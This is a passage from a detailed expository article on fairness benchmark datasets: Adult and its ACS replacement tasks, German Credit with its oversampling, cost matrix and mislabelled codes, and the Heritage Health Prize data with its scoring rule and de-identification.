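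The recovered amounts show that $50,000 was a high income. The median in 1994 was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Predicting a low income for everyone is therefore right more often for women and Black people than for the population as a whole. Ding and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on Adult, and its accuracy has the same pattern:

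| Group | Earned over $50,000 | Accuracy of always predicting "no" | Accuracy of logistic regression | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 24% | 76% | 85% | 9 points |
| Black people | 12% | 88% | 91.4% | about 3 points |
| Women | 11% | 89% | 92.7% | about 4 points |

Ding and colleagues call this unusual, because classifiers often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups. The result is less encouraging given the last column, which shows that the classifier is most accurate for the groups about which it has learned the least beyond the fact that few of their members earn more than $50,000. A researcher who compared only accuracy between groups could conclude that Adult favors women.

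Fabris and colleagues report that predicting a low income for everyone is correct for 93% of Black people, but the reconstructed data gives 88%. The lower figure is more plausible. If 93% were right, the logistic regression would be less accurate for Black people than a constant prediction, which is possible but unlikely for a classifier that is much more accurate than a constant prediction overall.

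### What happens when the cut-off moves

Changing the cut-off can create or hide a difference between groups even if nobody's income changes. Suppose five men earn $18,000, $28,000, $34,000, $45,000 and $60,000, and five women earn $12,000, $17,000, $22,000, $30,000 and $52,000. One man and one woman earn more than $50,000, so the base rates are equal. But four men and two women earn more than $25,000, a difference of 40 percentage points. With a cut-off of $10,000, everyone counts as a high earner and the difference disappears.

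Ding and colleagues tested this on their reconstruction with cut-offs from $6,000 to about $70,000. At each cut-off they trained a gradient boosted decision tree, a classifier that adds up several small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its accuracy, the demographic parity gap between men and women, and the difference in their true-positive rates all varied substantially with the cut-off.

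They then tried to remove the parity gap with three methods: Zemel and colleagues' 2013 recoding, Hardt and colleagues' adjustment of a finished classifier's predictions, and Agarwal and colleagues' method, which refits the classifier repeatedly, changing how much its errors count, until the gap is small.

These methods lost significantly more accuracy in removing the gap when the cut-off was near $25,000, close to the median, than when it was near $50,000. A paper that tests only on Adult can therefore understate how much accuracy fair models would lose when predicting ordinary incomes.

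Ding and colleagues also found that when they enforced demographic parity with the method of Agarwal and colleagues, the violation of equal opportunity rose steadily with the income cut-off. The degree of conflict between these two fairness measures on Adult therefore depends partly on the choice of $50,000.

High cut-offs also leave few positive cases to learn from. Ding and colleagues held back 13,755 people for testing. If that group had the same makeup as Adult, it contained about 500 women who earned more than $50,000, and the number falls as the cut-off rises. Estimates of true-positive rates became so uncertain at high cut-offs that the methods were difficult to compare. The supplement repeats the experiment with methods set to enforce equal opportunity instead of parity, with very similar results.

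The experiment puts the 2013 method at a disadvantage compared with the others. Ding and colleagues chose its settings at the $50,000 cut-off to maximize accuracy minus the parity gap (the 2013 study's Delta), then kept them for every other cut-off. Some of the change in its performance may therefore come from settings that no longer suited the data. But the unadjusted classifier's parity gap also changed a lot, which these settings can't explain, and this is enough to show that the $50,000 cut-off affects the results on Adult.

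### Five replacement tasks

Ding and colleagues proposed new datasets from the American Community Survey and defined five prediction tasks. The Census Bureau sends the survey to about 3.5 million households a year, and people must answer it by law. For each task, the table gives the number of rows for the whole country in 2018 and the accuracy of a majority-class baseline, a logistic regression and a gradient boosted tree.

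| Task | What to predict | Who is included | Rows | Baseline | Logistic regression | Boosted tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income over $50,000 | Workers over 16 with an income of at least $100 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance | People under 65 with an income below $30,000 | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 75.6% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Same address as a year ago | People aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 73.7% | 75.7% |
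| ACSEmployment | Being employed | People aged 16 to 90 | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 74.3% | 78.5% |
| ACSTravelTime | Commute of more than 20 minutes | Employed people over 16 | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 57.4% | 65.0% |

The 2013 study left out the baseline of predicting the same outcome for everyone. On ACSMobility, logistic regression beats that baseline by only 0.1 points, so a fairness method that removed the parity gap by making the same prediction for everyone would lose almost no accuracy.

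Each task is available for all 50 states and Puerto Rico for each year from 2014 to 2018, which makes 255 datasets per task. Researchers get these datasets through a software package, folktables, which also lets them define their own tasks.

The new data remove some of Adult's oddities. Researchers can set any income cut-off. Asians and Pacific Islanders have separate codes, and people of more than one race have their own. ACSIncome uses a single code for "husband/wife", so its relationship column no longer directly reveals a married person's sex.

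But another task, ACSPublicCoverage, has the same problem. It includes a column for whether someone gave birth in the past year, which is blank for all men and for anyone under 15 or over 50, so an answer of either yes or no identifies a woman. A researcher who wants to test what happens without the sex column has to remove this one as well.

### Differences between states and years

Ding and colleagues used the larger data to check whether a result from one place holds elsewhere. On ACSIncome, they measured the parity gap between white and Black people. The 2013 method reduced the gap by about ten percentage points in some states and hardly at all in others. Adjusting the predictions of a finished classifier lowered accuracy by less than one point in some states and by nearly five in others.

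They also trained classifiers in California, Texas, Indiana and New York and tested each in the other 49 states. Accuracy and the gap could each rise or fall. A classifier that satisfied demographic parity in its home state often violated it elsewhere. This is direct evidence of poor external validity, even between states in the same American dataset, with the same survey questions and year.

Time made less difference. Classifiers trained on national data from 2014 were slightly less accurate on 2018 data, but their parity gaps stayed almost the same, with or without a fairness method. But this comparison covers only four fairly calm years, so it doesn't show that a result from 1994 still holds.

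Another experiment compared training one classifier for the whole country with training a separate one in each state and adding up the results:

| Method | National: accuracy | National: gap | By state: accuracy | By state: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| 2013 method | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
| Adjusted predictions | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

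Every method was more accurate when applied state by state. At the national level, the 2013 method lost three points of accuracy and reduced the gap by only about one, while adjusting the predictions removed nearly the whole gap with a smaller loss of accuracy. The 2013 study had reported very small gaps between men and women on Adult.

This isn't quite a fair test of the method, though, because Ding and colleagues took its settings from a software tutorial on Adult, didn't tune them for the new task, and protected race instead of sex. The result still shows that settings chosen for Adult can fail badly on a very similar question about income. That matters because a user with a new dataset may well start from the published settings.

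Ding and colleagues went further and conjectured that no method would beat adjusting the predictions of a good classifier on any of their datasets. They based this on a theorem by Hardt and colleagues, which shows that if a classifier is about as accurate as the data allow, setting separate cut-offs for the groups is the best way to meet the fairness requirement. They believe that well-tuned collections of decision trees come close to that level of accuracy on census data. If they are right, many of the more complicated methods compared on Adult have no advantage on this kind of table, at least when a user is allowed to treat the groups differently.

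They also argue that larger and newer data don't automatically reduce disparities. On the reconstructed Adult, a boosted tree correctly classified 58.0% of high-earning white people and 46.5% of high-earning Black people, a difference of 11.5 points. On the 2018 ACSIncome data, the figures were 66.5% and 51.7%, a difference of 14.8 points. They attribute this to persistent social inequality.

Their own threshold experiment shows a weakness in this comparison. About 76% of people in the 1994 data earned $50,000 or less, compared with 63.1% of those in ACSIncome in 2018. The wider difference may therefore be partly because $50,000 was a more ordinary income in 2018. A cut-off at the same percentile in both years would have better tested whether disparities had persisted.

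### How far the new tasks have displaced Adult

Software makers and researchers have adopted the new tasks. Fairlearn's *ACSIncome*, a documentation page for a widely used fairness toolkit, presents the dataset as an improved alternative to Adult and provides the incomes in dollars. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *ACSIncome*, use a version covering 195,665 people from California in 2018, with sex as the protected attribute.

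Researchers still use Adult, however, as the papers from 2025 and 2026 described earlier show, and some test on both Adult and the new tasks. So far the new tasks seem to have supplemented Adult more than replaced it, though a handful of papers is too few to show how usage has changed across the field.

The new tasks also have limits, some of which Ding and colleagues acknowledge. All the data come from the United States. Some states have very few people from certain groups, so conclusions about those groups may be highly inaccurate, and a test that includes them may only appear to assess fairness. Ding and colleagues also say that the datasets are meant for comparing algorithms and that nobody should base substantive conclusions about inequality on them alone.

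Having 255 datasets to choose from for each task creates problems that Adult doesn't have. Two papers that both report results on ACSIncome may have used different states, years and income cut-offs. Ganesh and colleagues' version covers only California, for example, and results from one state often don't hold in another. A researcher could also, deliberately or not, choose a state where a new method happens to do well. Testing on many states and reporting all the results would avoid this, but it would take more computing.

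Better data also do not give the prediction a purpose. ACSIncome keeps the $50,000 cut-off by default so that it can replace Adult, and it is just as unclear who would need to guess a worker's income. ACSPublicCoverage is closer to a real decision, since a health agency might want to find people on low incomes who lack public insurance and offer them help. But the agency would need to know who is eligible and not enrolled, and the target records only who is covered.

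## German Credit: 1,000 loans from the 1970s and a variable that does not record sex

Unlike Adult, German Credit involves a prediction with a practical use, because a bank considering a loan wants to know whether the customer will repay it. Fabris and colleagues consider this link to real credit scoring the dataset's greatest strength, although the loans are half a century old.

The 1,000 rows describe people who borrowed from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. Of these, 700 kept to the loan contract ("good") and 300 did not ("bad"). Twenty columns cover the borrower's age, job, savings and housing, and the loan's purpose, size and length. Hans Hofmann, a statistician at the University of Hamburg, provided the table. StatLog, a project that compared classifiers in the early 1990s, used it before it reached the UCI repository.

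### Six times too many bad loans

Szepannek and Lübke (2021), in *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models*, report that the original sources put the bank's share of bad loans at around 5%. The share in the table is 30% because bad loans were deliberately oversampled. This gives a classifier more bad loans to learn from, but it also distorts the accuracy and fairness figures.

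Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 90% of good borrowers and 50% of bad ones. In the table, it gets 630 good and 150 bad borrowers right, for an accuracy of 78%, eight percentage points better than labeling everyone good. Among 1,000 ordinary customers of the bank, 950 would be good and 50 bad. The same classifier would then be 88% accurate, seven points worse than labeling everyone good.

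The oversampling also inflates the demographic parity gap. In the table, 42.1% of borrowers aged 25 or under have bad loans, compared with 27.2% of older ones. Weighting each bad loan by one-sixth (5/30) and each good one by 1.36 (95/70) undoes the oversampling, assuming that the sampled loans are typical of their kind. The shares of bad loans then fall to 8.2% and 4.4%. The difference between the age groups, which is also the demographic parity gap of a perfect classifier, shrinks from 14.9 percentage points to 3.8.

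Equalized odds is safer in this respect. Its two rates are calculated separately among good and bad borrowers, so they don't depend on how many of each the sample contains.

### What a wrong decision costs

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's official page for the old file, *Statlog (German Credit Data)*, states that the dataset "requires use of a cost matrix". The matrix assigns 5 to treating a bad borrower as good, 1 to treating a good borrower as bad, and 0 to a correct decision. The copy on OpenML, Hofmann's *German Credit dataset* (1994), comes with the same matrix.

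If a borrower has a probability p of being bad, lending has an expected cost of 5p and refusing has an expected cost of 1 − p. Lending is therefore cheaper only when

$$5p<1-p,\qquad\text{that is, } p<\tfrac{1}{6}$$

So a bank that used the matrix would refuse anyone with a risk above about 17%, while a classifier designed for accuracy would refuse only those above 50%. The table compares four rules, two of them invented classifiers, by their cost per 1,000 borrowers.

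| Rule | Good borrowers approved | Bad borrowers refused | Accuracy in the dataset | Cost in the dataset | Cost if 5% of loans are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to everyone | 100% | 0% | 70% | 1,500 | 250 |
| Lend to no one | 0% | 100% | 30% | 700 | 950 |
| Lenient classifier | 90% | 50% | 78% | 820 | 220 |
| Strict classifier | 60% | 80% | 66% | 580 | 430 |

In the dataset, the lenient classifier is the most accurate of the four but costs more than refusing everyone. With the bank's real share of bad loans, it has the lowest cost. A researcher who wants to know which classifier a lender should prefer therefore needs both the cost matrix and the true share of bad loans.

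Fairness papers usually omit the cost matrix. Zemel and colleagues, in 2013, and Tayebi and colleagues both used accuracy measures that count the two kinds of error equally. This is defensible in a comparison of algorithms, but it means that researchers measure the parity gap at a cut-off that the dataset's documentation advises against. Two age groups can have equal shares of people below a risk of 50% and very different shares below 17%, so a method that closes the gap at one cut-off may leave a large gap at the other.

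The matrix presumably reflects only the bank's losses. A creditworthy applicant who is refused might lose much more than a fifth of what the bank loses on a bad loan.

### The applicants the bank refused

*Fairness Definitions Explained* calls the people in the dataset "loan applicants", but the dataset leaves out the applicants the bank turned away, and nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

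Recording only accepted applicants can hide discrimination or even make it appear reversed. Imagine 100 younger and 100 older applicants, of whom 80 in each group would repay. The bank accepts all the older applicants but only the 50 younger ones who look safest, and 48 of those 50 repay. In the bank's records, 96% of younger borrowers are good, compared with 80% of older ones. A classifier trained on these records would rate younger applicants as safer, and a researcher might conclude that older people need protection, even though the bank refused half of the younger applicants and none of the older ones.

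A demographic parity gap on German Credit therefore compares predictions only for people the bank had already approved. To find the gap among all applicants, a researcher would need at least the refused people's characteristics. Measuring accuracy or equalized odds for all applicants would also require the refused people's outcomes, which don't exist.

In *Fairness Beyond Binary Decisions*, Kanubala, Valera and Gupta argue that the amount and length of a loan are also part of the lender's decision, so discrimination may already have influenced them. Length is a strong predictor of whether a loan is bad. In Szepannek and Lübke's training data, 12% of the shortest loans (up to about eight months) were bad, compared with 58% of those longer than about 44 months. If the bank had steered some customers into longer loans, a classifier would treat the length as evidence that those customers were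 riskier borrowers.

### How the labels got mixed up

In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping showed that the documentation most researchers relied on was badly wrong. The corrected file is in the UCI Machine Learning Repository as *South German Credit* (2019). Szepannek and Lübke count corrections to 11 of the 20 columns. Seven had labels attached to the wrong codes. The other four appeared to contain measured quantities but contained codes for ranges, such as 1 to 4 for how long someone had lived at an address.

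The most conspicuous error is in the column for foreign workers. The old documentation reverses the labels, so 963 of the 1,000 borrowers are listed as foreign workers when only 37 were. About 11% of foreign workers (4 of 37) had bad loans, compared with 31% of everyone else. With the labels reversed, foreign workers appear nearly three times as likely to default as Germans, so a researcher who treated this column as a protected attribute would get the size of the gap right but its direction wrong.

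The correct codes were already available in German. The University of Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen* reproduces them from the data archive of the University of Munich, and they match those in a 1996 statistics textbook. The codes are points based on the judgment of experienced loan officers. For example, savings of at least 1,000 marks earn five points, while having no savings account earns one.

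Most of the wrong labels probably arose because someone numbered the lines of the table from top to bottom instead of copying the codes. The Munich table doesn't always list the categories in the order of their codes. For savings, the codes run 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 down the page. The old documentation, of which WU Vienna's *German Credit data* is a copy, has the same categories in the same order but numbers them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. This would not explain the reversed label for foreign workers.

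A remark in the old documentation supports this explanation. The documentation labels code 7 for the loan's purpose "vacation", and someone wrote "does not exist?" next to it, apparently after noticing that no loan had that code. In the Munich table, code 7 is education, which has no loans, and vacation is code 8, which has nine.

Fabris and colleagues point out that most of these errors don't change a classifier's results, because it uses only the codes, not their labels. But the errors do change what researchers conclude when they try to explain the data. Le Quy and colleagues report that 88.3% of people with no checking account were good customers, which would be odd. In the Munich table, this group consists of people who had at least 200 marks in their account or had received their salary there for a year or more. Only about half of those with no account were good customers.

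In the installment rate column, code 4 is the highest number but stands for the lowest band, installments below 20% of disposable income. Le Quy and colleagues, who call it the "highest installment rate", also found that fewer people paid it when the loan was large. So their result shows that small loans tend to take up a small share of people's income, as one would expect.

Parts of the corrected file are still doubtful. In Szepannek and Lübke's training data, 46% of borrowers who owned real estate had bad loans, compared with only 21% of those with no known property. They saw no plausible business reason for this and removed the column. With the old labels, owners would have looked like the safest group, so this correction may itself be mistaken. But the bank could also have produced the pattern by accepting people with poor prospects only when they had a house to offer as security. The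 loan amounts are also uncertain because, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, they are the result of an unknown transformation that preserves only their order. A figure of 5,000 marks may therefore not be the sum anyone borrowed.

### Why nobody can recover a borrower's sex

The error that matters most for fairness research is in the column that combines sex with marital status. The borrower counts below come from applying the Munich table's percentages to the 300 bad and 700 good loans.

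| Code | Correct meaning | Label in the old documentation | Borrowers | Share with bad loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Divorced or separated men | Divorced or separated men | 50 | 40% |
| 2 | Single men, and divorced, separated or married women | Divorced, separated or married women | 310 | 35% |
| 3 | Married or widowed men | Single men | 548 | 27% |
| 4 | Single women | Married or widowed men | 92 | 27% |

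The loan officers gave 2 points both to single men and to women who were or had been married. The file contains only the points, so the sex of the 310 people with a 2 is unknown. Everyone with 1 or 3 points is a man, and everyone with 4 is a single woman. Widows are a further problem, because the code table doesn't list them in any of the female categories.

The Munich table's separate percentages for the two groups with code 2 imply 204 single men and 106 women, but these totals don't show which of the 310 rows belong to the women. R Documentation's *Credit Default Data*, which describes a version of the same loans for users of the statistical software R, makes clear that the code combines two groups by labeling it "female-divorced and male-single".

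The old documentation has a fifth label, for single women, that matches no row. A researcher who follows it therefore counts everyone with code 2 as a woman and everyone else as a man. Le Quy and colleagues did this in 2021, two years after Grömping's correction, and reported 690 men and 310 women. About two-thirds of the people they counted as women are men, and 92 of the people they counted as men are single women.

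In total, this method gives the wrong sex to 296 people. Calling all 1,000 borrowers men would have been wrong for only 198.

Le Quy and colleagues also report that 35.2% of women and 27.7% of men were bad customers. With the correct totals, the figures are 59 of 198 women (29.8%) and 241 of 802 men (30.0%). The 7.5-point gap that researchers have been trying to remove with fairness methods shrinks to 0.2 points. It came mostly from marital status among men, since 37% of single men had bad loans, compared with 27% of married or widowed men.

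Closing the gap between the mislabeled groups doesn't guarantee that the gap between men and women closes. As an extreme case, suppose a classifier approves all 204 single men and 29 of the 106 women with code 2. It also approves 518 of the 598 other men and none of the single women. The approval rate is 75% in both groups the researcher compares, so the gap appears to be zero, but the classifier approves 90% of the men and 15% of the women.

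Fabris and colleagues name eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that used sex as the protected attribute on German Credit, and call such experiments "noisy at best". That description may be too mild, because noise would make the groups look more alike, while the wrong labels created a false difference between them.

To study sex on the corrected data, Szepannek and Lübke replaced the original column with an artificial one. They labelled each applicant male or female according to the state of their checking account, then swapped some labels at random to weaken the link. This is a reasonable way to test a method under known conditions, but it does not show how the bank treated real women.

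### Age, cut at 25

Age is the obvious alternative, because the file records it in years. Researchers usually separate borrowers aged 25 or under from older ones, as Kamiran and Calders did in 2009. According to Tayebi and colleagues, Kamiran and Calders found that this split had the greatest potential for discrimination.

The Munich table divides the borrowers into five age bands, which makes it possible to compare this cut with some others:

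| Younger group | People in it | Bad loans, younger / older | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or under | 190 | 42.1% / 27.2% | 14.9 points |
| 39 or under | 701 | 31.7% / 26.1% | 5.6 points |
| 59 or under | 949 | 30.2% / 25.5% | 4.8 points |

Choosing the age cutoff with the largest difference makes fairness methods look more useful, since they would have much less to correct with a cutoff at 39. It also tends to exaggerate the difference, because a researcher who tries many cutoffs on one sample will favor those where chance has widened it.

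Chance can't be the whole explanation, though. The borrowers are 19 to 75 years old, so there are at most 56 possible cuts. If age made no difference, a gap of 14.9 points between groups of 190 and 810 people would arise less than once in 10,000 samples, and the probability of a result that unlikely at any of the 56 cuts would be less than 1%. The true difference could still easily be smaller. For a cut chosen in advance, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7 to 23 points.

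Age 25 was a sensible place to divide this bank's borrowers, for better reasons than the size of the gap. The share of bad loans is between 25% and 28% in all four age bands above 25, so the older group is fairly uniform. The loan officers also put people of 25 and under in their own band and gave it the fewest points. Papers would still do better to report results for a second cut, particularly if they draw conclusions about age discrimination in general.

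### Measuring a gap with 57 young borrowers

Splitting the borrowers at age 25 puts 190 in the younger group and 810 in the older one. Researchers commonly hold back about 30% of the rows for testing, as Szepannek and Lübke did. A test set of 300 would contain about 57 younger borrowers and 243 older ones, so changing the prediction for one younger borrower would move the demographic parity gap by about 1.75 percentage points.

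The standard error is the typical distance between the gap in a random test set and the gap that the same classifier would have among an unlimited number of similar borrowers. If p is the share of a group that the classifier predicts to be good and n is the group's size, with Y for younger and O for older, then

$$\text{standard error}=\sqrt{\frac{p_Y(1-p_Y)}{n_Y}+\frac{p_O(1-p_O)}{n_O}}$$

For a classifier that approves 70% of both groups, this is

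$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{57}+\frac{0.7\times0.3}{243}}\approx0.067$$

A perfectly even-handed classifier will typically show a gap of several points in one direction or the other, and the gap will exceed 13 points in about one test set in twenty. With 200 test rows, the standard error rises to about 8 points.

These numbers are large compared with the differences between published methods. Tayebi and colleagues compare ten methods on German Credit, with gaps from 1.0 to 31.3 points. Eight of the ten gaps are below 13 points, so on a test set of 300 none of the eight would be clearly different from zero. The supervised version of their method has a gap of 1.0 points, the unsupervised version has a gap of 3.0, and the best rival methods with similar accuracy have gaps of about 4 to 7. The experiment is good evidence that these methods are fairer than an ordinary neural network, which has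 a gap of 31 points, but very weak evidence about which of them is the fairest.

Testing all the methods on the same borrowers reduces the effect of an unusual sample on comparisons between them, but not by enough. If two methods disagree about 10% of the borrowers, the difference between their gaps still has a standard error of up to 4.7 points.

Tayebi and colleagues report the largest gap from five runs, which probably shared a test set and differed only in how the training started. If each run had used a new random test set of 300, even a classifier with no gap in the population would have had less than a one in a thousand chance of staying within 1.0 points all five times. Repeating the training can show whether a method is stable, but it can't make up for having so few young borrowers in the test set.

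Equalized odds is even harder to measure, because it divides the groups again by outcome. Only about 24 of the 57 younger borrowers in the test set have bad loans. If a classifier wrongly approves half of the borrowers with bad loans in each age group, the difference between the two false-positive rates has a standard error of 12 percentage points. This imprecision weakens the advantage of equalized odds over demographic parity on an oversampled table.

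The small sample also makes accuracy hard to measure precisely. Szepannek and Lübke used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking, to measure how well their scores ranked good borrowers above bad ones. On their 300 test borrowers it was 0.554 (95% confidence interval 0.437 to 0.667). Some of their fairness-corrected models did slightly better than the uncorrected one, which they attributed to the small number of observations.

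Researchers can reduce the problem by testing on every row. Dai and colleagues split the data into five parts and predicted each part with a model trained on the other four, which gave predictions for all 1,000 borrowers. This lowers the standard error of the parity gap to about 3.7 points. Researchers can also test whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, instead of reporting only its size. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2022) developed a test of this kind for lenders in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*. Such a test would stop a paper from presenting noise as progress, but lowering the standard error to one point would still require about 13,600 borrowers in the test set alone.

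## Heritage Health: insurance claims released for a $3 million contest

Heritage Health is large enough to avoid German Credit's sampling problem. It describes about 113,000 patients, and Zemel and colleagues used enough rows that a 30% test set would contain more than 44,000. The prediction task also has a clearer purpose than Adult's, because a health network offered money for the predictions and meant to act on them. But the network altered the records to protect patients' privacy, and some of the changes probably affected older patients most, which matters because age is the usual protected attribute.

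### What the contest asked for

Heritage Provider Network (2011), a Californian organization that arranges medical care for health plan members, launched the Heritage Health Prize on April 4, 2011. Entrants had to predict which patients would go to hospital the following year and how long they would stay. After two years, the most accurate team would win $3 million if it passed an accuracy threshold and $500,000 if it did not.

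Kaggle, a company that runs prediction contests, released the data in three waves between April and June. Entrants trained their models on patients' insurance claims from years 1 and 2 and the number of days the same patients spent in hospital in years 2 and 3. They then used the claims from year 3 to predict the number of days in hospital in year 4, which only the organizers knew.

Jonathan Gluck, an executive at Heritage Provider Network (HPN), said in Healthcare Informatics' *Trying to Solve Preventable Readmissions with Predictive Analytics* (2013) that HPN wanted to find patients who were likely to go to hospital and prevent some of those stays through earlier care. For HPN, a positive prediction would be a reason to give a patient extra attention, though an insurer could use the same prediction to avoid covering the patient.

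### Scoring on the logarithm of days

For each patient, the scoring rule compares the logarithm of the predicted days, p, with that of the actual days, a. It adds 1 to both numbers first, since zero has no logarithm:

$$\text{score}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\ln(1+p_i)-\ln(1+a_i)\bigr]^2}$$

Lower scores are better. Under this rule, predicting 0 days for someone who spends 1 day in hospital is as bad as predicting 7 for someone who spends 15, because the predicted value of 1 + days is half the actual value in both cases. An error of one day therefore matters much more for a short stay than for a long one.

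The rule also favors low guesses. If a patient is equally likely to spend 0 or 15 days in hospital, the average is 7.5 days, but the prediction with the best expected score is 3 days. A model that did well in the contest would therefore tend to underestimate how many hospital beds HPN needed.

The scoring also affected which kind of model did best. Malitskaia (2013) compared several standard statistical models in *Interaction Analysis of the HHP Multi-Dimensional Model*. A model that first predicts whether a patient will have any days in hospital, and then how many, did best on the raw number of days, but an ordinary linear regression beat it on the contest's logarithmic scale.

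Nguyen and Mishra, in *Modeling Hospitalization Outcomes with Random Decision Trees and Bayesian Feature Selection*, also tried starting with a yes-or-no question. They classified patients by their nearest neighbors, predicted zero days for everyone in the "no" group, and ran a regression on the rest. All three versions did worse than a regression on only age, sex and a score for other illnesses. Nearest neighbors may have been a poor classifier here. But predicting zero days for the whole "no" group also treats a patient with a 2% risk the same as one with a 40% risk, and the contest rewarded predictions that reflected that difference.

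### How the contest ended

Nobody reached the threshold of 0.40. In June 2013 HPN gave the $500,000 to POWERDOT, a team of former rivals that had joined forces in October 2012. The team beat more than 39,000 entries, according to Heritage Provider Network's *$3million Heritage Health Prize Challenge Continues* (2013).

CLIST, a site that collects contest results, lists a final score of 0.46 for the entrant in eighth place, so POWERDOT's winning score was about 0.46 or slightly lower. *The Leaderboard Problem*, a notebook on how entrants could manipulate the rankings, gives two baselines for comparison. The best constant guess, 0.209 days for every patient, scored 0.486, and a guess of zero for everyone scored 0.522.

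Market Makers, the winner of the first interim prize, published a simplified version of its program in *Code for a Respectable HHP Model* (2011). The simplified version ran in under half an hour and scored about 0.4635, enough for 55th place out of 510 in September 2011.

The last column of the table shows the share of the variation between patients, on the logarithmic scale, that each model explained. It equals one minus the ratio of the model's squared score to the squared score of the best constant guess.

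| Prediction | Score | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 0.486 | 0% |
| Regression on age, sex and other illnesses (Nguyen and Mishra) | 0.478 | 3% |
| Market Makers' simplified program | 0.4635 | 9% |
| Best model of Nguyen and Mishra | 0.463 | 10% |
| Eighth place, final ranking | 0.46 | about 11% |
| Threshold for the $3 million | 0.40 | 32% |

The leading teams explained only about a tenth of the variation, and after two years of hard work they had improved little on a program that anyone could run in half an hour. Malitskaia reports that the team in first place at the second interim prize had combined 79 models.

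HPN seems to have thought better data would help, since it offered the $3 million again to the top teams and promised them fuller records. El Emam, Arbuckle and colleagues, who prepared the data for release, had warned before the contest ended that their privacy measures might put the threshold out of reach. They suggested comparing models trained on the data before and after those measures to see how much accuracy had been lost. The threshold may also have been unrealistic from the start. To reach it, a model had to explain three times as much variation as the leading models did, and accidents and sudden illnesses are hard to predict from any claims data.

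The scores were so close that the ranking depended partly on which patients Kaggle used for scoring. During the contest, the public leaderboard covered 30% of the 70,943 test patients. *R Slopegraphs and the HHP Leaderboard* reports that when Kaggle scored every team on the full set, POWERDOT rose from fourth place to first, while the blogger who wrote the post fell from 80th to 111th.

Entrants could also manipulate the public scores. *The Leaderboard Problem* describes an entrant who takes two sets of predictions, submits many random mixtures of them, and combines those that score better than average. The public score improves even though the entrant has learned nothing about patients in general. Kaggle guarded against this by keeping most of the test patients out of the public ranking. Fairness researchers don't have this protection. The released files omit the year 4 outcomes, so researchers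 have to set aside test rows from the earlier years, and they can check their results on those rows as often as they like.

### What the files contain

The final release, in June 2011, was a 52.7-megabyte download, according to KDnuggets' *Heritage Health Prize final data* (2011). The Market Makers program shows how the files are laid out:

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| Members | Age band at first claim; sex |
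| Claims | Type of condition, procedure, specialist and place of treatment; length of stay; delay before payment; coded identities of the doctor and the company that sent the bill |
| Drug counts | Prescriptions in each month, with 7 or more as the top value |
| Laboratory counts | Tests in each month, with 10 or more as the top value |
| Days in hospital | Days in year 2 and year 3, and whether HPN had cut the patient's list of claims |
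| Target | Patients to predict for year 4, with the days left blank |

Age and sex are the only demographic columns, and both have missing values. Researchers therefore cannot use these files to check whether a model treats patients differently by race or income.

A patient can have dozens of claims, so researchers first have to summarize them. The Market Makers program counts each patient's claims by condition, specialist, procedure and place, and adds figures such as the longest hospital stay. This gives about 140 columns, and the team made others that the published program leaves out.

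Each row of the resulting table is a member-year, one insured person in one year. The 2013 fairness study used 147,473 rows. Malitskaia had 76,038 rows for the first year, so if the study used the same first-year table, about 71,400 of its rows are from the second. The data cover only about 113,000 patients, so at least 34,000 of them must appear twice.

Malitskaia also measured how well age predicts days in hospital, using the contest's logarithmic scale. Ten age groups alone explained 4.4% of the variation between patients. Another 45 variables, probably the claim counts for 45 types of condition, explained 5.3%, and both together explained 7.2%. Adding age therefore contributed only 1.9 percentage points, so the other variables already accounted for more than half of the variation that age explains. Some proxies are obvious, such as pediatrician visits for age and pregnancy claims for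 sex.

### How HPN disguised the patients

US law allows a company to publish health records without patients' consent if nobody can reasonably identify the patients. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* (El Emam, Arbuckle and colleagues, 2012) describes how a team that included staff of HPN and Kaggle met this condition for the contest data.

The team considered three ways someone might identify a patient. A neighbor or former spouse might know the person's age, sex and some details of their treatment. Someone might compare the files with California's list of voters, or with a hospital discharge database that the state's hospitals contribute to and researchers can buy. The team concluded that protecting patients against the first would also protect them against the other two.

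HPN accepted a 5% chance that someone could correctly identify a given record, so at least 20 HPN members had to share each combination of facts that a neighbor might know. Up to 0.8% of records were allowed to exceed the 5% limit, because 0.8% of 5% is 0.04%, the share of people who are unique in data that meet an established federal standard.

The team first replaced the identity numbers of patients and doctors with codes and capped days in hospital and payment delays at the 99th percentile. They also limited the number of claims per patient to the 95th percentile, since a neighbor might recognize someone with hundreds of claims. In all, 9,556 patients (8.5%) lost some of their claims.

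HPN decided that no risk was acceptable for some patients, including people with HIV, people who had had an abortion, and people with rare and visible diseases. The team removed these patients completely.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist on the contest's advisory board, tested an early version of the data and found that a doctor's pattern of treatments could reveal the hospital. The team then deleted a doctor's code wherever it estimated that fewer than 20 doctors in the network had the same pattern.

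For the remaining columns, a program compared more and less detailed versions and kept the most informative combination that met the risk limit. For example, the options for age were single years or bands of 5, 10 or 20 years, and the program chose 10-year bands, with everyone aged 80 or over in one group. It kept exact totals for days in hospital up to two weeks and grouped all longer totals, which the files show as 15.

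Finally, an independent programmer simulated the neighbor's attack 10,000 times. Each time, the program picked a patient, gave the neighbor up to five facts of each kind, and guessed at random among the matching records. The guess was right in 0.84% of attempts. When the neighbor also knew which facts belonged to the same claim, the figure rose to 3.67%, still below the limit.

### Side effects for fairness research

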